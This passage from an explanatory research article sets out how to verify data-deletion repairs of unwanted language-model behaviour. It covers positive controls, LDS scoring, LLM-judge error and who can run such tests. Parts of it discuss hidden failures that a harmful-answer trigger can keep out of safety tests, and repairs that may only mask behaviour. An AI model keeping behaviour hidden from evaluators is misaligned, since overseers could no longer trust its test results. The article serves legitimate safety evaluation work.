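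The average failure rate after a repair could hide large differences between training runs. Suppose one repair has failure rates of 3, 3 and 3 percent over three runs, and another has 0, 0 and 9 percent. Both average 3 percent, but a developer who trains only one final model takes a much bigger risk with the second repair, so it is worth reporting every run as well as the average.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also defend influence functions against the criticism that they can't predict the effect of deleting one example. In a large dataset that effect is tiny compared with the variation between training runs, so a low correlation between the predicted effects and those measured in a few retrained models may only reflect noise.

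### Checking that the search can succeed

If the three targeted runs had averaged 8 percent, either no small group of examples caused the failure or the method didn't find it. A positive control helps distinguish these explanations because the developer planted the responsible data and knows where they are. Without the control on bad financial advice, readers could have blamed poor attribution for all of Rosser and Lee's failed deletions.

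Retraining is necessary in the control too, because counting the planted examples a method finds can be misleading. In Rosser and Lee's control, EK-FAC found slightly more of the bad examples than the activation method did, yet the model retrained after EK-FAC's deletions gave about twice as many misaligned answers as the one retrained after the activation method's. Luck may explain some of that gap, but the examples a method misses could also do disproportionate harm.

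A control is useful only if it is about as hard as the real problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, including risky financial advice. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on unrelated web text and compared the activations on the first few tokens. The average difference pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning. For one model trained on financial advice, it translated into words such as "stocks" and "investments".

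Activation-based attribution may therefore look better in such a control than it would on a failure from ordinary training. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed these traces, so this bias may be smaller in Rosser and Lee's control, where half the data was ordinary conversation. A control would match the real task more closely if researchers planted a few hundred bad examples among tens of thousands and deleted the same share of the data as in the repair.

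### New prompts and coherent answers

Testing a repair on held-out failures shows whether it fixes more than the collected cases, but held-out failures from the same source as the failure set may share its wording. Testing on reworded prompts shows whether the repair depended on a particular phrase. For OLMo 2, this means testing instructions such as "use only exclamation marks" as well as word limits.

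Harder prompts matter because users can try again. If each attempt is independent, a model that fails 8 percent of the time fails at least once in ten attempts 57 percent of the time. Lowering the failure rate to 3 percent still leaves a 26 percent chance.

Tests of unrelated abilities can show whether the failure became rarer because the model got worse in general. Suppose the original model gives 100 coherent answers and 8 contain the failure. After retraining, 50 of its 100 answers are gibberish, and 4 of the coherent ones contain the failure. The overall rate has fallen from 8 to 4 percent, but the rate among coherent answers is still 8 percent. Rosser and Lee noticed one such false repair because the retrained model had also lost its other assistant habits.

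Counting only coherent answers will make the repair look more effective than it is if the model becomes incoherent mainly on the prompts that used to cause the failure. It is safer to compare failure rates only if the repaired model is about as coherent as the random controls. The judge's instructions also affect the scores. Rosser and Lee's judge at first gave the mid-trained model low scores for wandering off the subject, and they had to tell it to ignore this when scoring the behaviour.

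Even good average scores can hide churn, so it also helps to compare the old and new models' answers case by case.

### Returning the deleted data

If deleting some examples removes a failure, putting them back should restore it. Returning them to the same dataset only repeats the baseline run. Adding them to different data that doesn't produce the failure is more informative, because it tests whether the examples can cause the failure without the rest of the original dataset.

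Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to coding problems, and the model began to refuse. The matching control is to add the same number of random examples, since any broader training might have the same effect.

Deletion and addition can give different answers, and each combination has a likely explanation:

| Failure after deletion | Failure after adding the examples elsewhere | Likely explanation |
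|---|---|---|
| Falls | Appears | The examples caused it |
| Falls | Doesn't appear | They only cause it together with other data, or deleting them weakened training in general |
| Stays | Appears | They can cause it, but so can other examples |
| Stays | Doesn't appear | The method chose the wrong examples |

The bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied belongs in the third row, because a small part of it was enough to cause the failure. A deletion test alone could have made the deleted part look harmless.

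### How researchers score attribution methods

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by their linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. Calculating it takes four steps:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of its examples. This sum is the method's prediction.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its output on a test case.
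4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the outputs, then average over many test cases.

A score of 1 means the method put all the subsets in the right order. Park and colleagues recommend training 100 to 500 models for the test, so Jiao and colleagues consider it infeasible for larger language models.

Training randomness lowers the score even when the attribution is perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, write λ for the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets. If the true correlation is ρ and the researcher averages R runs for each subset, the measured correlation is

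ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

This holds exactly for ordinary correlation and approximately for rank correlation. Using their typical values of λ, the formula gives these maximum scores for a perfect method:

| Model and data | λ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI sentence pairs | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

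Vary and colleagues estimated λ from as few as two runs per subset and corrected for it. With this correction, they also reproduced the usual five-run score using two to five times fewer training runs.

A high LDS still doesn't guarantee that deleting the top-ranked examples will repair the failure. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples cause a failure, and each random subset contains half of the data. Almost every subset will then contain between 35 and 65 of the bad examples. The score measures how well a method distinguishes a model trained on 40 of them from one trained on 60, but a repair depends on what happens when nearly all of them are removed. If 35 are enough to cause the whole failure, the random subsets provide very little information about how to fix it.

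Rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects, so a method that predicts a tenth of each true change can get a perfect score. The score is also averaged over test cases, so a method can do well on most of them and badly on the failure set. These objections follow from the definition of LDS, and the two kinds of test can still agree. On image classifiers, for example, TRAK had a high LDS and also found small groups of images whose deletion changed a prediction.

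A low LDS can mislead as well. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) studies models that include interactions between examples. One such model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the real results, but its LDS was 0.39 because the score adds up the effects of individual examples. The paper therefore measures the effect of removal separately. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) includes a test closer to repair, which counts how many top-ranked examples must be removed before a prediction flips.

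### When the judge is wrong

The failure rate often comes from an LLM judge's labels. To check their judge, Xiao and Aranguri asked a person to label 250 answers it had labelled harmful and 250 it had labelled clean. The person's labels differed from the judge's on 47 of the 500.

This sounds like a small error, but in the real test more than 90 percent of the answers were clean according to the judge. Even a low rate of missed harmful answers could add up to more than all the ones it caught. The paper gives only the total agreement, so the true rates depend on how the 47 disagreements split. For the deletion of the probe's top 30,000 pairs, which lowered the judged rate from 7.63 to 2.86 percent, three possible splits give:

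| The 47 disagreements | Before | After | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean answers that the judge called harmful | 6.2% | 2.3% | 63% |
| Half of each kind | 15.6% | 11.7% | 25% |
| All harmful answers that the judge missed | 25.0% | 21.1% | 15% |

The reduction is 3.9 points in every row, so we can be fairly confident that deletion helped, but less confident that it removed most of the failure. Having people check more of the answers labelled clean would settle the question.

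This calculation assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on both models. If the repaired model learned to apologise before giving a harmful answer, for example, the judge might miss more of its failures. To detect this, a person can label answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them.

It is also better to use different judges to find the data and to test the repair. Xiao and Aranguri used GPT-5-mini both to choose the prompts for their probe and to score the retrained models, so a quirk in its judgments could have affected both steps.

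### Failures that are only out of sight

Standard safety tests can miss a failure in OLMo 2 because they contain harmful requests without the formatting instructions that trigger it. Tests could also miss a failure after a repair that changes only what triggers it.

Briefly fine-tuning the repaired model on unrelated text can help reveal whether the repair only hid the unwanted behaviour, since hidden behaviour sometimes returns. Comparing activations can also help. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent the activation differences they had measured, and it identified the purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But they tested models fine-tuned on narrow data, and the differences would probably be fainter after ordinary training.

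Steering can give a false alarm when used to test a repair. Xiao and Aranguri's behaviour vector produced harmful answers even in the copy of OLMo 2 saved before preference training, before the model had learned the failure. A repaired model that fails under steering may therefore be no worse than one that never had the problem. Any test for hidden behaviour also needs to be run on a model that never learned the failure.

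### What a proper test costs, and who can run it

Ranking the data usually costs less than retraining the model. Even the LLM judge, the most expensive of the three main ranking methods, cost about $500 for the OLMo 2 pairs. The estimated cost was $30 for the probe and $320 for gradients, based on 12 and 128 hours on an H100 (a data-centre GPU) at $2.50 an hour. Xiao and Aranguri ran the probe on a cheaper GPU for about $10. In the Olmo 3 experiments, Rosser and Lee spent most of their time and money on retraining, even though they trained on only 1 percent of the data.

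Three targeted runs, three random runs and three runs with the deleted data added elsewhere make nine, and a positive control adds more. Each extra cut-off needs its own targeted and random runs, although the ranking methods can share the random ones. With about 40 training runs, Xiao and Aranguri could have tested 13 versions of the data three times each. They covered more versions instead, which makes sense when looking for a repair but gives weaker evidence for any one version.

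Most people outside the company that made a model can't run these tests, because they would need the training data, the training code and a copy of the model saved before the stage in question. Xiao and Aranguri describe the OLMo family as the only recent, competitive open models with all of these available. If the weights are public, outsiders can compare activations or fine-tune the repaired model. If they can only send the model prompts, they can measure how often it fails but can't tell whether the change in the data was responsible, because the developer might have added a filter that blocks bad answers or changed something else in training.

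Publishing more than the final model would help others check a repair. Vary and colleagues released the outputs of their retrained models so other researchers can score new attribution methods without repeating the training. A developer that can't share its data could still let outsiders test the random-removal models alongside the repaired one with their own prompts. The outsiders would have to trust the developer about which data each model was trained on.
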